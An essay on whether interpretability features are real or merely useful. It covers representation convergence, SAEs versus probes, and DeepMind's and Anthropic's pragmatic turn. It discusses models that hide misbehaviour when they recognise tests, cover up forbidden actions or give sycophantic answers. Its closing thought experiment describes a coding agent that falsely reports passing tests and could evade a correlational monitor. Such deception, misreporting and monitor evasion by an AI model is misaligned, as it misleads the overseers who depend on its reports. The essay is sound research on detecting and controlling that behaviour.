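If different networks independently learned the same features, this might be evidence that the features are more than accidents of one training run. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

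Researchers can compare a vision model with a language model using captioned pictures. For each picture, they find its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's activation space and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model's, then count how many match. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours (10/1,023).

Another common measure, CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA makes large models look more alike than they are. The score rises with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated activations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to score highly by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated both effects by shuffling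 the captions, then corrected for them in 204 pairs of models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when they measured similarity by shared neighbours instead.

They conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances or the overall shape. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this, finding that relationships also converge across the whole space, but it agrees that the convergence weakens as the test demands more exact distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what models are converging to.

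Agreement between networks could come from the method, the training data or the world. Tests with shuffled captions and untrained networks help to rule out the method. If two networks still look alike with random weights, the similarity between the trained ones may not come from learning.

Shared training data is harder to rule out as the reason models agree, since most large language models were trained on many of the same web pages. Agreement about something false is one useful sign of its influence. If two models both connect a bull's anger with the colour red, the connection comes from a popular myth in their training text rather than from how bulls behave. Training models on separate texts would be a better test, though even those texts would come from people with similar interests.

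Agreement between systems is stronger evidence that their representations reflect the world when the systems learned from different kinds of input. Vision and language models place some of the same things near each other, which is fairly good evidence of this sort, although people chose both what to photograph and what to write in the captions. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) recovers a shared space from different people's brain data without matching up what they had seen. A shared web crawl cannot explain this result, but people's similar brains and surroundings could. Agreement among people also doesn't show that language models represent things the same way.

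Even perfect convergence would leave much of the dispute about features unresolved. Rotating a model's activations does not change which ones are neighbours, and the two dictionaries for the activation (2.6, 0.8) describe the same points with the same neighbours. Convergence therefore supports structural realism, which is belief in the relations, more than belief in a particular list of features. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection about content, arguing that similarity measures cannot determine whether two models that agree both represent "cat" or both represent "cat or fox at dusk".

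Models can also share information that they don't use in the same way, or at all. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on reasoning problems and found that their average similarity (CKA) was 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on an answer and 0.274 in the layers afterward. The number of dimensions usually stays the same throughout a model, so the inflation that Gröger and colleagues found probably doesn't explain the drop. The models seem to represent a problem in similar ways at first and then process it differently.

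### Choosing between equal predictors

When two explanations predict equally well, scientists often prefer the one that is simpler or fits better with what they already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations of neural networks by such "explanatory virtues".

An observation supports a theory more if the theory needed no adjustment to fit it. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. If the Earth and the other planets orbit the Sun, as Copernicus held, this has to happen whenever one planet overtakes another. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could account for it only by adding an extra circle to a planet's motion and adjusting it to match. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's theory more than Ptolemy's. By the same reasoning, one feature that explains a model's behaviour on ten tasks deserves more belief than ten features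 that each explain one.

There is also a statistical reason to prefer simpler explanations. Complicated ones can fit accidents in the data, so they often do worse on new cases. But if two explanations give the same answer to every question anyone could ask, the simpler one predicts no better, and some other argument would have to show that it is more likely to be true.

*The Dead Salmons* gives an example in which simplicity does not single out one circuit. A tiny network has an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose a researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking that the output still equals X. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both nodes all pass. A preference for small circuits rules out the one with both nodes but leaves the other two tied. Swapping A and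 B leaves the network unchanged, so no other theoretical virtue can favour one over the other either.

Perfect symmetry is probably rare in trained networks, but the problem doesn't depend on it, since Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that were both accurate and minimal. In the tiny network, an intervention is a better way to choose between circuits than any theoretical virtue, such as simplicity. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1. Someone who thinks that only B matters would predict 0, and the same test on B refutes the view that only A matters. Only the circuit with both nodes is consistent with both results, and the preference for small circuits had ruled it out.

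## Whether usefulness is enough

Someone who has to stop a model lying to its users may not care which of two equally good predictors is the true explanation. Pragmatists think this attitude is right in general. The argument runs:

1. Researchers posit features and circuits in order to predict and control models.
2. Experiments can show how well a construct does this.
3. Two people who agree about everything a construct will predict and control will act in the same way, even if only one of them calls it real.
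4. A question isn't worth asking if no answer to it would change what anyone does.
5. So once a construct helps people predict and control a model, no further question about its reality matters.

The third premise covers everything the construct *will* predict, including in untested conditions, but the conclusion is about a construct that has helped so far. Two people can agree about every result to date and still expect different results in the future, because one thinks the feature is real and the other thinks it has only happened to correlate with the results so far. They could then act differently.

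People who call themselves pragmatists may also mean different things. Some treat usefulness as the goal. A researcher can choose projects for their practical value and still believe that features are real, just as an engineer can believe in atoms. Others treat usefulness as evidence, because an insight that helps with an independent task is more likely to be true. Both positions are compatible with realism. A much stronger view is that being real is nothing more than being useful. The philosopher William James came close to it in *Pragmatism* (1907), where he called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". Rorty's view of beliefs and one reading of Goedecke's post are similar.

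The best-known pragmatists in interpretability treat usefulness as the goal and as the evidence, but they don't define reality by it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) asks for insights that are "true and useful" and warns that true ones are not necessarily useful, which would make no sense if "true" meant "useful".

### How DeepMind and Anthropic changed course

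On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a problem that stands in the way of artificial general intelligence going well, and measures progress on a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that substitutes for the real goal. It had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and says it learned little from this about what SAEs were good for.

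Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers built a vector for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector.

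However, the value of this experiment depends on what the vector represents. If it represents only "this is a test", subtracting it shows how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. If it also represents something about misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the 8%, and the model might never act that way in ordinary use. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they call it an important confounder. So even a researcher who only wants a better safety test has to find out what the vector represents.

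The DeepMind team treats SAE features mainly as a source of hypotheses, and argues that researchers should test any hypothesis in terms that don't presuppose interpretability concepts. In their view, showing that steering with a vector made from evaluation-related prompts increases blackmail is stronger evidence than showing that an SAE feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent evaluation awareness. They still suggest, in a footnote, that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. This is a fairly realist claim about what networks are like.

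Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to focus on decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

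Features and circuits are therefore one level of description among several, which fits the pluralism of Williams and colleagues. But Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Whether a model knew an action was forbidden is a question about an internal state with a particular content, and a merely convenient description would be a poor answer. Neither team says whether a network has one correct set of features, or whether a feature that passes every practical test is more than a good description.

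*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a recent Anthropic tool made of two copies of a language model trained together. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful explanations. Even so, the texts helped auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

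yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, points to a limitation that the researchers themselves acknowledge, which is that the first copy might make inferences of its own and describe things the activation does not encode. An auditor could then read about a suspicion that the model never had. yogesh thinks that interpretability has two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving some metric, and that the metric tends to take over. The worry is reasonable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did check their cases with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Those checks are what make the texts evidence about the model.

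Some researchers still want an account of the network itself. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire present their work on neurons as a way to study a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy".

### Losing to a simple probe

DeepMind changed course after a prediction failed. The team had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they did well on prompts similar to those examples, but they were clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half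 of the gap.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets. They made the task difficult by providing few examples, making one class rare, mislabelling some examples, or testing on a different kind of data. They then compared a set of standard methods with a set that also included SAE classifiers. The SAE classifiers sometimes did best on individual datasets, but including them brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, until the researchers got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers add that newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better but do no better on tasks like these.

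When SAE features lose to a baseline, they are dispensable for that particular task, but they may still be real. A thermometer is more useful than a theory of molecules for predicting whether a pond will freeze tonight, and that isn't evidence against molecules.

One reason why the probes won is visible in the arithmetic. If e is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, a probe with weights w reads

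w·h = z_1·(w·D_1) + z_2·(w·D_2) + … + w·e

A classifier that sees only the SAE's coefficients has no access to the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did worse on new kinds of prompt than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had apparently lost something relevant to harmful intent. This is evidence that the SAE's dictionary was incomplete, but the directions it did contain could still be real. The better performance of a probe trained on the original activations also doesn't show that the model uses that probe's direction.

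The results do count against the more specific claim that the SAE found the model's own unit for harmful intent, because one feature should then have been enough. Either the SAE missed that unit, or "harmful intent" is a category that matters to developers but has no single unit in the model. If the prediction had come true, realists could have argued that SAE features generalise well because they are the concepts the network works with.

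### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the mixed record of SAEs differently in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. Probes can't discover unknown concepts because they need labelled examples of a concept the researcher already has.

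Nanda reached the same view from DeepMind's experiments. In one, researchers found SAE features that were active on names the model knew something about, and others that were active on names it didn't. Adding the first kind could make the model invent answers about unfamiliar things, and adding the second could make it say "I don't know" to easy questions. Nanda and colleagues consider this more convincing than finding a vector that disrupts a model's refusals, which is easy to do, because the researchers found these features without using refusals in the search.

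Success in discovery is weaker support for realism than it may seem, because a good hypothesis can come from anywhere. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but the evidence for the ring came from chemistry. A better argument would compare how often hypotheses from SAE features and hypotheses from random directions pass independent tests. If those from SAE features passed much more often, the simplest explanation would be that many of the features track something in the network.

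Tools used for discovery can also be compared with simpler methods. In one exercise, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal and a second group had to find it. SAEs helped, but the second group also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Nanda and colleagues admit that some of the solutions therefore amounted to a fancy text search.

The results for neurons are similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. A method that learns from labelled examples has an advantage at detecting whatever the labels describe, whether the network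 is made of neurons, SAE features or something else. That advantage doesn't extend to every way of acting on a known concept, since Shone and Dunlap could steer models with neurons about as well as with trained methods.

### Tools that work for unknown reasons

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the older goal four days after DeepMind's announcement. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, still wants to understand fully how neural networks work. His case can be put as follows:

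1. Safety tools matter most for models more capable than today's, and in situations that nobody has tested.
2. A tool that works for unknown reasons may stop working there without warning.
3. Someone who knows why it works is better placed to predict when it will fail.
4. So safety needs true accounts of what happens inside models, as well as tools that pass today's tests.

Gao compares gaining this kind of understanding to switching to a proper debugger from print statements, which programmers add to show a few values as a program runs. A study by Shone and Dunlap shows what can go wrong without it. They examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on a test of that knowledge, so the training had worked by this measure. But after examining the neurons, Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they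 tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who relied on the test score could release a model that still contained the hazardous knowledge.

A pragmatist can reply that the developers used a bad test, and that a better one would check whether an attacker could recover the knowledge. Nanda and colleagues expect such problems. They warn that a lie detector that caught only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark full of them but fail on strategic deception, so researchers should keep looking for ways their tests could mislead them. They also accept tasks that test understanding directly, such as finding a model's hidden goal, and would welcome a complicated method from ambitious reverse-engineering if it worked.

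They also doubt that deep explanations transfer as well as Gao hopes. An accurate account of one network may not apply to the next, and researchers can test neither an explanation nor a tool on a future model. A partial understanding, however, was enough to repair the tests of Sonnet 4.5.

The record up to 2025 gives the pragmatists some support. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, believes strongly in deep causal theories and compares AI researchers who reject them to structural engineers who think they don't need models of wind shear. But in August 2025 he could not name a clear case where interpretability had made AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt.

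A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that nobody could have chosen to work on mechanics or evolution by this method, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may lead to the largest breakthroughs, but think curiosity already draws more researchers to it than its results justify. The two sides disagree about how to divide the field's effort, and both could be realists.

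Gao's argument gives people a good reason to want true accounts, but it doesn't show that anyone has one. A false account that feels like understanding could even be dangerous if it makes people trust a tool too much. The difficulty for pragmatists is that even with better tests, a developer eventually has to rely on a tool in untested conditions, and needs a reason to expect one tool to keep working and another to fail.

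### Two monitors with the same score

Suppose a coding agent sometimes falsely reports that its program passed every test. A developer has two monitors that read the agent's activations. Monitor A reads a direction that the agent uses to produce false reports. Monitor B reads a direction that records how often the program has failed so far but does not affect the report. In the developer's 1,000 transcripts, most false reports come after many failures, so each monitor catches 90 of the 100 false reports and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 honest ones.

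The developer doesn't know which monitor reads which kind of direction, and more transcripts of the same kind would not help. But other observations could separate them. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| False reports caught in the original transcripts | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False reports that remain after deleting the direction from the agent's activations | 12 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
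| False reports caught when the agent lies after few failures | 88 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| False alarms on honest reports after many failures | 5 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The deletion experiment is the most direct test of whether the agent uses a direction, but a real result would rarely be so clear, because other parts of the network may take over. The developer should therefore also try interchange interventions between honest and dishonest runs. The weights may provide further evidence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary results suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

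The difference matters when the agent's tasks or training change. If the developer starts giving the agent easier tasks, it will rarely fail many times before lying, and monitor B will miss most of the lies. If the developer trains the agent not to set off monitor B, the agent can stop recording its failures and keep lying. To avoid monitor A, it would have to stop lying or find another way to lie. Monitor A could still fail if more training moved the computation elsewhere, so the developer should repeat the deletion experiment after each round of training.

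A pragmatist can point out that every row in the table records a prediction or an intervention. On this view, monitor A is just more useful than monitor B, and calling its direction "real" adds nothing. James allowed for cases like this by defining truth as what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole", because an idea that fits all our experience so far may not fit later experience as well.

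But the developer has to choose a monitor now, before anyone can see how each one performs in the long run. The deletion experiment did not catch any lies, but it helps the developer choose because it supports the claim that the agent's false reports depend on this direction, which is a reason to expect monitor A to work on tasks nobody has tried. A pragmatist might answer that experience has shown causes to be generally more reliable guides than correlates. That is a good reason to prefer monitor A, but only for someone who already distinguishes what the agent uses from what merely accompanies it. So if "useful" means "has worked so far", it also matters whether the agent uses the direction.

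The two sides nearly agree if "useful" includes predicting what would happen under any conditions. A modest realist who says that the agent uses a direction may mean only that a wide range of interventions on that direction, including many that nobody will ever carry out, would change the report in certain ways. James could accept most of that as long-run usefulness.

Even then, a useful model can be false. Navigators can reliably find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, and they don't need to believe the sphere exists. A fact can also be useless. Suppose the developer permanently deletes the agent and all its records before running any of these experiments. Nobody could then use either monitor or find out which was which, but it would still be true that the agent's false reports had depended on the direction that monitor A read.
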